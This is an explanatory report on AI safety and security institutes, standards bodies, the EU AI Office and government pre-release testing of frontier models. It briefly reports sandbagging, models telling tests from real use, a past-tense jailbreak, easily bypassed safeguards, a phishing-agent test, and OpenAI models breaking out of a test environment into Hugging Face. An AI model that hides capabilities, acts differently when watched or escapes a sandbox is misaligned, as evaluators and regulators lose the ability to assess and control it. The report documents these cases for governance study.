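# National AI safety and security institutes, standards bodies and the distribution of international leadership since 2023

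## What AI institutes, standards bodies and regulators can each do

An AI institute is a body that a government runs or mandates to study and test the most advanced AI models. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 as "AI Safety Institutes", and both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names. About ten governments now have one, and most of the institutes belong to one international network. They work alongside standards bodies and regulators, which are older and have very different powers. An institute may find that a model helps people build weapons but be unable to delay its release, while a regulator that knows much less about the model may be able to order it off the market.

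### Frontier models and the case for state testing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry. Governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Araujo, Fort and Guest, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a 2026 World Internet Conference report co-led by experts from Beijing and Cambridge, also defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or training compute.

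Testers have to choose which models to test before they know what the models can do. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British institute was then called, used two proxies to choose, the amount of computing power used to train a model and how widely its developer planned to make it available. It hoped to find a more rigorous method over time.

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, made the political case for state testing a week before the summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that only the companies building AI were testing it for safety, and that they were also racing one another. He said governments should not rely on these companies "marking their own homework", and that only governments could properly judge a risk to national security. He proposed starting with a testing institute rather than a law, asking how anyone could "write laws that make sense for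 something we don't yet fully understand".

The ministry that houses the institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave more practical reasons in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Developers' own tests followed no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests, such as those involving weapons, need secret knowledge that companies do not have.

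Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this private, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. University scientists cannot check a result by rebuilding the model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The leading companies also keep systems in-house that are more capable than anything they sell.

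### What an evaluation can and cannot show

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. The AI Safety Institute described four evaluation techniques in February 2024, and its early results illustrate each.

The cheapest kind of test is a set of questions. The institute's researchers put 101 microbiology questions to models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. In red-teaming, people try to break a model's safeguards or draw out abilities it is supposed to withhold. Working with the company Faculty AI, the institute found that basic prompting defeated one model's safeguards immediately. An uplift study asks how much a model adds to what a malicious person could already do with a search engine. This comparison matters most for policy, because a model that only repeats what is on the web adds little danger. The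 last kind of test is for agents, which are models that use tools and carry out plans. The research lab METR told one to steal a student's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from. Models have improved enormously since, so these numbers are only of historical interest.

Success in such a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability, such as breaking into a simulated network. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the prompts and tools that bring it out (capability elicitation). The model may also have performed below its ability, a pattern called sandbagging that researchers have produced in experiments. Evaluations can therefore establish that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a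 study of weaknesses in AI governance, puts it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between test results and what happens in use. Many benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to, partly because multiple-choice questions allow shortcuts. Models can also score well and still behave badly. In one experiment, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Nor can anyone list every failure in advance. For example, researchers got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The report adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes a clean result harder to trust.

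DSIT's founding paper for the institute allowed for some of this by stating that the institute would not designate any system as "safe". The difficulty is greater for a law that requires models to pass a test, because a pass is weaker evidence than a fail. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* accepts that mandatory evaluation may be necessary but argues that it will not be sufficient if a model can conceal what it can do.

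### What each kind of body produces and what it can compel

An AI institute produces private reports to developers, advice to ministers, published research and sometimes software. The British institute's testing framework, Inspect, is free to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that several other national institutes and independent evaluators have adopted it. The institute cannot compel a company to disclose information, change a model or hold back a release, and it sees unreleased models only because companies agree to show them.

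Standards bodies produce technical standards, which are agreed documents that set out requirements or methods. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, while the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) have narrower fields. CEN and CENELEC do this work for Europe. Standards bodies work slowly because they try to involve every interested party in the drafting. Their standards are voluntary and gain legal force only when a contract or a law refers to them. The EU has a formal version of this called the harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law in question.

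Some government agencies that are not standards bodies in this sense also write voluntary guidance. One is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the American center. The center is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on NIST's draft voluntary guidance for running uplift studies.

Regulators make binding decisions. The clearest example for frontier models is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the office prefers to start with informal exchanges with a developer's staff, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers only if those fail.

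Legal powers alone do not keep a regulator informed. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That was a few weeks before the EU AI Office's powers took effect. The office may also have too few staff to use them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the think tank Pour Demain that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

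### One hypothetical release

Suppose a company in California plans to release a model in six weeks, and the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The British institute receives early access to the model under a voluntary agreement. Its testers find that the model can take over a simulated company network, and that one way of phrasing a request gets round the safeguards. They tell the developer, which alone decides whether to fix the safeguard, postpone the launch or go ahead on the planned day. The American center might run similar tests under its own agreement, but neither body can block the launch.

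An ISO committee may earlier have agreed on a document about testing or risk management that the developer now claims to follow, but ISO does nothing about this particular model. A bank that buys the model could write that document into the contract, and the bank could then hold the developer to it.

If the model is going on sale in Europe, the AI Office should have heard of it long before. Providers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its risks, but they do not need the office's approval before launch. If officials doubt that the developer has dealt with the hacking problem, they can ask informally, then demand documents under article 91 of the act, obtain access to the model and evaluate it under article 92, and require corrective measures under article 93. In a serious case they can seek the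 model's restriction, withdrawal or recall. Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, an institute can test the model without anyone's permission. The American center assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found them level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. Regulators have less control over open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. An order to withdraw the model would stop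 further official downloads but leave every existing copy in use.

### The first-wave model and the bodies that have left it

The usual description of AI institutes comes from Araujo and colleagues, who in October 2024 grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" with three defining features. First, the institutes focused on safety in the sense used at the Bletchley summit, meaning misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models, and left most other AI questions to other agencies. Second, they were governmental. None had regulatory powers, but they had access to secret information and some leverage over companies, since refusing a voluntary test might lead to a compulsory one. Third, they were technical, with researchers at their centre.

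The institutes had three functions, which were research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were part of all three. Research covered new tests and work on what would count as a good argument that a system is safe. Work on standards can be divided into developing a standard, which means working out good practice and drafting it, and setting one, which means turning the draft into a rule. The British institute developed standards but left setting them to others. Cooperation included agreements with companies and other institutes, the summits, and the international scientific report that Bengio chairs.

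The institutes' lack of powers was partly a choice. Araujo and colleagues thought it kept them small, quick and out of political fights, and made it easier to work with companies. They also reported the objections that an institute that depends on developers' goodwill may become too close to them, and that voluntary testing may reduce support for legislation. They conceded that a single agency with both the expertise and the powers might write better rules. Even in 2024, not every institute fully matched the general pattern. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own.

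The American center has moved furthest from the first-wave model, though it is still a governmental, technical body that works through voluntary agreements. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the page that sets out its present mandate, lists "demonstrable risks" as its focus and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Loss of control does not appear. The center also has commercial and diplomatic duties that first-wave institutes did not have. It assesses adversaries' AI systems, works for American dominance of international standards, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

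The British case is less clear. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes a mandate that shifted twice in 15 months, from broad safety to national security. Yet the AI Security Institute's listed research areas still include alignment (whether systems behave as intended), the control of misaligned systems, and models' ability to copy themselves or evade human control. On that evidence, it remains a first-wave institute with a changed emphasis. The EU's AI Office was never a first-wave institute. Araujo and colleagues distinguished it from that group in 2024 because it was a regulator that also did an institute's work, and the powers it gained in August 2026 have widened the difference.

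### What a country's influence rests on

Countries draw influence over frontier AI from four sources: the developers and computing power on their territory, technical staff and money, legal authority over a market, and the ability to bring others together.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which develop the strongest publicly available models as of late 2026, all have their headquarters in California, although Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based mainly in London. The best open-weight models come from China. A host government can pressure its companies without passing a law. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and the institute regained access after 17 days, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount.

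Britain's institute is strong in staff and money, with £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Founding an institute is much easier than building that capacity. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

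The EU's main asset is its legal authority. Its rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based; The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. A developer could avoid such requests by giving up its European customers, so the EU's influence depends as much on the size of its market as on the text of the law.

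Countries that have none of the leading AI developers can still gain influence by hosting international summits. India hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit, the successor to Bletchley and to later meetings in Seoul and Paris. A host can choose the subject and the guest list, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised fair access to computing power and data alongside the testing of models.

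## November 2023 to November 2024: the first institutes and their network

In November 2023 two governments announced AI institutes. A year later nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes, although four of the ten members had not yet opened one. Nine of the ten had first agreed to cooperate on testing on the second day of the Bletchley Park summit.

### Two agreements at Bletchley Park

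About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). On the first day, 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Kenya. New Zealand signed in October 2024.

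In the declaration, the governments acknowledged that the most advanced models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or a failure to control them. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to identify shared risks and build shared evidence about them, while each government would make its own policies in response, "recognising our approaches may differ". They also promised to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research" on frontier AI safety. They wrote that developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The signatories created no organisation and set no deadline, though they hoped to meet again in 2024.

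A smaller group met on the second day and went further. It consisted of Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom, together with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Under the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would ensure that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. It would work with other governments "with aligned interests and relevant capabilities", and would share results with countries where a model was going on sale, if it could do so safely. Almost all the companies were American, so most of the governments had few domestic frontier models to test and gained mainly the prospect of learning what the Americans and the British found.

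The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models. The British hosts called this "state-led testing" in the chair's summary, but the testing statement used weaker wording. In it, governments only recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", and a private laboratory could do those evaluations. Neither text obliged a company to hand over a model or to act on the results.

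Some participants had wanted to turn the voluntary commitments into law. Others had suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, and make it pass through "gates" before release, or that officials should start testing models during training. The summit left all of these proposals for later meetings in South Korea and France. Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that the country had no plans to legislate in the meantime.

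China's part in the second day is harder to establish. Its invitation had been contentious, and the former prime minister Liz Truss had asked Sunak to reconsider it and work with allies instead (Chatham House, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda*, 2023). Reuters first reported that the second day's talks did not include Chinese representatives. A later Reuters story (2023) reported that China said it had attended a ministerial meeting that day, and that a British spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that China's delegate, the vice-minister Wu Zhaohui, attended the leaders' closed-door meetings. China was therefore probably present on both days, but neither its government nor any Chinese developer was party to the agreement on testing.

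### How the Frontier AI Taskforce became the British institute

Britain could launch an institute on the last day of the summit because it could build on an existing taskforce. The government had set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2023) and later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. It had £100 million, a chair (the technology investor Ian Hogarth), a research team that had been recruiting since July, and a pledge from leading companies to give it priority access to their models.

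The taskforce had three jobs, and only its safety research went to the new institute. Finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capabilities stayed with policy officials in DSIT, the science ministry. The institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate advanced systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and researchers who did not otherwise share it. The ministry also thought the institute could act as an intermediary between rival developers, because competition law and worries about intellectual property discouraged them from talking directly.

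Ministers created the institute by administrative decision, without an act of Parliament, and presented its functions to Parliament in a policy paper. On the day of the launch, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, informed a House of Lords committee in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023). She wrote that some national security tests could expose a private company to legal trouble if it ran them itself, an argument for state testing that the policy paper left out. Creating the institute this way was quick, but later ministers could change its name and priorities just as easily.

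The government promised to keep funding the institute at its 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the need continued. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the sum at about £50 million a year in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). At first the institute had more trouble finding staff than money. In its *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. His main measure of progress was the team's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 since November. Recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. By then the institute had begun testing unreleased models.

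### Executive Order 14110 and the institute inside NIST

The American institute began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed two days before the summit and the Federal Register (2023) published on 1 November. The order gave two kinds of work to the Commerce Department, which includes the standards agency NIST.

The order gave NIST the job of writing voluntary guidance. Within 270 days, NIST had to produce a generative AI companion to its existing AI risk framework, start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, and issue guidelines for red-teaming powerful models, which the order called "dual-use foundation models". The term covered general models that could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, help a hacker find and exploit software flaws automatically, or escape human control by deceiving people.

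The department also had to require developers to report what they were training, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Its authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Until officials wrote a better definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

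The two tasks were linked because, once NIST had written its red-teaming guidance, companies would have to report the results of tests based on it. NIST could not compel anyone, but its guidance would have influenced what developers had to tell the government.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American safety institute on 1 November, while in Britain for the summit. The order's provisions on NIST and on reporting do not name it. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2023), the Commerce Department explained that the institute would help the department carry out its new responsibilities. The institute would develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content, provide test environments to researchers, and work with similar institutes in "ally and partner nations". The emphasis on standards came from NIST, which had spent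 decades writing them with industry. Unlike Britain, which had started with a team of researchers who tested models, the United States added testing to an agency that wrote guidance.

Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director, and Elham Tabassi, who already worked at NIST, became its chief technology officer, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*. More than 200 companies, universities and other organisations joined a consortium to help with the institute's research and guidance.

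Congress gave the institute much less money than Britain had given its own. The 2024 spending bill provided "up to $10 million", in the words of Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding*. NIST's overall budget fell by more than 10% in the same year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned for more money for the agency. The administration asked for another $47.7 million for 2025 to cover the institute and NIST's wider AI work.

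The institute's legal footing was also weak, because a later president could revoke the executive order and Donald Trump was campaigning on a promise to do so. In October 2024 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies asked Congress to give the institute a basis in statute before the end of the year. The institute tested AI companies' models but could not stop a release, which may explain their support. In a July letter, companies had praised it as a place to develop voluntary standards.

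### The British-American memorandum and the Seoul statement

The two institutes formalised their partnership in a memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a common approach to evaluations, including the methods and computing systems behind them, and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also planned to do technical research together, look into exchanging staff, and share information across all their work, subject to national laws and contracts. In practice, contracts limited this sharing, because an institute that had promised a developer confidentiality could not pass on what it had found.

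Other pairs were making similar arrangements. Singapore had agreed to work with the British institute on testing tools when the institute launched. Britain also had partnerships with Canada and France, and in April 2024 the EU's AI Office and the American institute agreed to develop evaluation tools together (Atlantic Council, 2024). With half a dozen institutes or more, separate agreements between each pair would soon have become unwieldy. CSIS argued that a common network would also save money by avoiding duplicate research, and spare companies from having to prove a model safe by different measures in different jurisdictions.

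At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed on testing at Bletchley agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which refers back to the Bletchley session. They praised the new institutes, said that they wanted their technical methods to be compatible, and declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The statement lists many activities that this cooperation "may include", such as exchanging information about models' capabilities and limitations, monitoring harms and incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. It contains no timetable, budget or rule for admitting members. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the launch of the network at the same summit.

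The network's membership had changed by September 2024, when Raimondo and the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, invited the members to a first meeting in San Francisco. Kenya had replaced Germany and Italy on the list. Both countries were still represented through the EU's AI Office, although France was too and kept its own seat. Members without an institute could attend if they had an "equivalent government-backed scientific office", according to the invitation, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (NIST, 2024).

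### The San Francisco launch

The Network met for the first time on 20 and 21 November 2024, two weeks after Trump had won the presidential election. Its members adopted a mission statement, published by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), in which they called the Network a forum for technical experts and chose four areas of work:

- **Research:** studying the risks and capabilities of advanced AI with outside scientists, and sharing the most relevant results.
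- **Testing:** working towards common good practice, possibly through joint tests and shared results.
- **Guidance:** finding common approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
- **Inclusion:** giving countries at every level of development access to information and tools.

Each of the four is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could withhold its test results without breaking a promise. CSIS had advised the members beforehand to choose a few specific projects, set dates for them, and perhaps list the risks they would test for. The mission statement includes neither dates nor a list of risks.

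In a more detailed side agreement on risk assessment, members said that assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve many kinds of participants. They also reported on a pilot joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, led by American, British and Singaporean experts.

The money was for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or altered. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists contributions totalling more than $11 million. USAID, the American aid agency, set aside $3.8 million. South Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia $1.42 million a year. The Knight Foundation offered $3 million, the AI Safety Fund (financed by developers and philanthropists) $1 million, and the Omidyar Network $250,000. The total counts only one year of the Australian and South Korean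 money, and would be nearly $16.7 million with all four South Korean years. However, USAID's share was for AI work in developing countries generally, of which synthetic content was only one part. None of the money was for running the Network, and Britain, which had the best-funded institute, was not among the donors.

The United States became the Network's first chair, and the members left its governance and how often it would meet for later discussion. At the same event, the United States announced a domestic taskforce, led by its institute, to test models for national security risks. The taskforce included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the National Security Agency, so security agencies were involved in the institute's work well before the institute changed its name.

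In a panel discussion at the meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported mandatory testing of advanced models, which went further than the governments had. He also warned that governments would have to be careful about how they imposed it, TIME reported.

### The ten founding members

The table below shows the situation in November 2024. Much of it comes from CSIS, which drew on public documents and conversations with officials. A dash means no figure is known.

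| Member | Host | Founded | Mandate | Size | Power to compel developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | No institute | – | – | – | None |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 | Research on the risks of advanced AI | C$50 million, period unspecified | None |
| European Commission | The Commission's own AI Office | Early 2024 | Enforcing the AI Act, research, promoting innovation | About 50 staff expected in its AI safety unit | Yes, but over general-purpose models only from August 2026 |
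| France | No institute; the state bodies LNE and Inria planned an evaluation programme | Programme announced May 2024 | Test methods for general-purpose models | – | None |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Early 2024 | Guidance and evaluation methods | – | None |
| Kenya | No institute | – | – | – | None |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Early 2024 | Research and testing tools | – | None |
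| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, under the science ministry | November 2024 | Research, including on synthetic content | $1.8 million a year for synthetic content alone | None |
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 | Testing advanced models, safety research, sharing information | About £50 million a year; 23 technical researchers in February 2024 | None |
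| United States | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Announced November 2023, working from early 2024 | Standards, guidance and evaluations | Up to $10 million for 2024 | None of its own; the department could require reports under Executive Order 14110 |

CSIS put most members' annual budgets at around $10 million, though Britain's was about six times that. It put the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30, most of them technical. Nearly all the institutes planned to do research, build and run tests, publish guidance and encourage other countries to use it. Some had already released software for testing language models, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. Only the EU's office would also investigate breaches of the law.

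An institute's host organization affected what it could readily do. The British institute sat in a ministry and could brief ministers directly. Singapore's belonged to a university and South Korea's to a research institute, which gave them scientists but kept them further from policy. The American and Japanese institutes were in agencies that already worked with industry on technology and standards.

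Australia, France and Kenya joined the network without an institute, and South Korea opened its own days after the San Francisco meeting. CSIS found that neither Australia nor Kenya had clearly said whether it would create one. In early 2025, France combined the work of several existing public bodies in a national institute for AI evaluation and security. Australia announced an institute in November 2025. The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, has more than four times as many technical staff as it had in February 2024.

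### How far Britain led

British ministers quickly claimed the credit. In a press release from the Seoul summit, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes* (UK government, 2024), Sunak called the British institute "the first of its kind" and said numerous countries had "followed suit". Donelan said Britain had "spearheaded the global movement on AI safety".

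Whether Britain was first depends on the date used. Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, Harris announced the American one on 1 November, and the British institute formally opened on 2 November. The gap of a few days mattered much less than Britain's taskforce, which had been hiring researchers for months before the United States had an institute. In February 2024, the British institute was already testing unreleased models while the American one was still appointing its first leaders.

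Some members of the network may have followed Britain's example, but the United States and the EU did not. Japan and Singapore had welcomed the British institute at its launch and set up their own within months, with similar names. Canada and South Korea came next. The United States, which had most of the frontier developers, set up its institute as a result of an executive order that Biden signed before the summit opened. The EU, the only member with binding powers, created its AI Office to carry out a law that the European Commission had first proposed in 2021.

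Britain's record as a convener is better. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a London think tank, judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that Sunak could point to some real successes, including the attendance of Harris and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* called Britain's leading role "something of a coup" for Sunak, since few people would have expected it at the height of the Brexit crisis. Both were written in the days after the summit, before anyone could know whether the agreements would last. The Network's membership is stronger evidence, because every member except Kenya had been present when Britain brokered the testing agreement a year earlier.

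Britain did not keep control of what it had started. By the end of 2024 an American had launched the Network, an American city had hosted it and an American institute chaired it, although the British institute was larger and better funded. In a paper that Microsoft helped to fund, CSIS argued that the United States should want this role because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies, and because the meetings would give American officials direct access to the EU's AI Office while it was drafting its code of practice for frontier developers. CSIS also argued that the United States should earn the leadership with money and staff rather than simply insist on it. Britain could bring governments together and show them how a testing team worked, but the models they wanted to test were mostly American.

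### Membership and existing alliances

Critics could say that the Network looked like a group of US allies and partners. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea are all treaty allies of the United States. Singapore is a long-standing security partner, and Biden had designated Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024. China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were not members, although all five had signed the Bletchley Declaration and its commitment to an internationally inclusive network of research.

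The organisers stated this preference openly. Sunak had described the testing agreement at Bletchley as one among "like-minded governments and AI companies". Raimondo, announcing the San Francisco meeting, spoke of coordinating with "our allies and like-minded partners" on the "rules of the road" for AI. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic majority leader, used the same phrase in a recorded message to the meeting and warned against letting the Chinese Communist Party write those rules.

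There were practical as well as political reasons to limit membership. Governments meant to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or making weapons, and they could hardly share the methods or results with a rival. CSIS also warned that a larger group would find it harder to agree, and that members without technical expertise would make cooperation harder. It suggested asking applicants to show what they could contribute.

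Technical ability does not explain the Network's membership, however. Australia and Kenya were members but had no institute. China was not a member, though it had some of the strongest developers outside the United States. On the day the meeting opened, one of them, DeepSeek, announced a model that appeared to be the first to rival OpenAI's best reasoning system. If the Network had chosen members for their knowledge of frontier models, it would have had a strong reason to include China. Kenya's membership is easier to justify by the goal of inclusion, since without Kenya the Network would have had no African member and hardly any experience of how AI affects poorer countries.

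Secrecy is a better reason for limiting membership, but it applies to only part of the members' work, such as the tests of unreleased models for dangerous capabilities that the British and the Americans were running with developers. It does not apply to the Network's first research agenda, on deepfakes and other synthetic content, or to its pilot test, which used a model anyone could download. The members could have opened that work to Chinese or Indian scientists without revealing anything sensitive. For these projects, the choice of members looks more like a decision about whom to write rules with than a security precaution.

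Sunak had already answered the complaint about China at Bletchley, where he told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had thought it would never agree to anything, and that "both were wrong", Reuters reported. He included China in the discussion of risks but left it out of the testing. Raimondo took a similar position in September 2024. According to ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she told reporters that all sides wanted to avoid some dangers, such as the use of AI with nuclear weapons, and that the organisers were still working out which other scientists might come. Scientists from governments outside the Network did receive invitations.

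Other initiatives kept the broader membership. In January 2024, representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations took part in the first meeting of the panel advising on the International AI Safety Report. At Seoul, 16 companies, including a Chinese developer, promised to set thresholds for risks they would consider unmanageable. China's government, however, had no part in the statement that led to the Network.

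## How governments test models before release, 2024 to 2026

A pre-release test is an outside body's evaluation of a model before its developer makes it generally available. The British institute was running such tests by February 2024. Later that year, it and the American center jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published a long technical report on each. Both models are now far less capable than the leading ones, but the reports still show how a test works and how far its results can be relied on.

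### The steps of a test

Neither institute can require developers to provide a model, so testing begins with an agreement. In August 2024 the American center signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has its own arrangements with developers.

The developer also decides what kind of access the testers get. For closed models, the American center sends its questions through a cloud service, much as a paying customer would. Whether the model's safeguards are on matters a great deal, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one, and an attacker with months to spare may get round a refusal that stops a tester who is short of time. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this concern about the first version of that model, which the British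 institute tested before its release in June. The post inferred from Anthropic's documentation that the institute had only shallow access, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down its safety filters.

By 2026 testers could get more access to models. When the American center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it used versions without system-level safeguards, the protections that developers add around a model. These versions still had the refusals that developers had trained into them. These details come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

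The testers next choose a few risk areas. In 2024 these were hacking, biology, and software and AI development, with safeguards as a fourth area for Sonnet. They included software development because a model that cannot do something dangerous itself might still help build a system that can.

Then the testers try to bring out the model's full ability, a step called capability elicitation. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes then called themselves, described a trial run on a separate set of tasks. Staff checked the results for faults that held the model back, such as a confusing prompt, and fixed them before running the full test.

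For many tasks the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task and of its tools, such as a command line. The model proposed an action, and the software carried it out on an isolated virtual computer and sent back the result. This continued until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. The institutes counted a hacking task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, a measure known as Pass@10. This measure suits hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked and can try again.

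To put a new model's scores in context, the institutes gave the same tasks to models already on the market. If a new model does no better at hacking than one that has been public for months, its release probably adds little danger. The institutes also compared models with people, using the scores of PhD-level experts for biology and, for the American hacking challenges, the time the fastest team took in the original competition. British reviewers graded each of their hacking tasks by the skill it needed, from "technical non-expert" (such as a software engineer with little security knowledge) through "cybersecurity apprentice" (one to three years' experience) and "practitioner" (three to ten years) to "expert".

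Finally, the institutes shared initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before the companies released the models. They published their findings four weeks after Sonnet's release on 22 October and 13 days after o1's on 5 December. The British institute withheld its biology results both times. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but not their results.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

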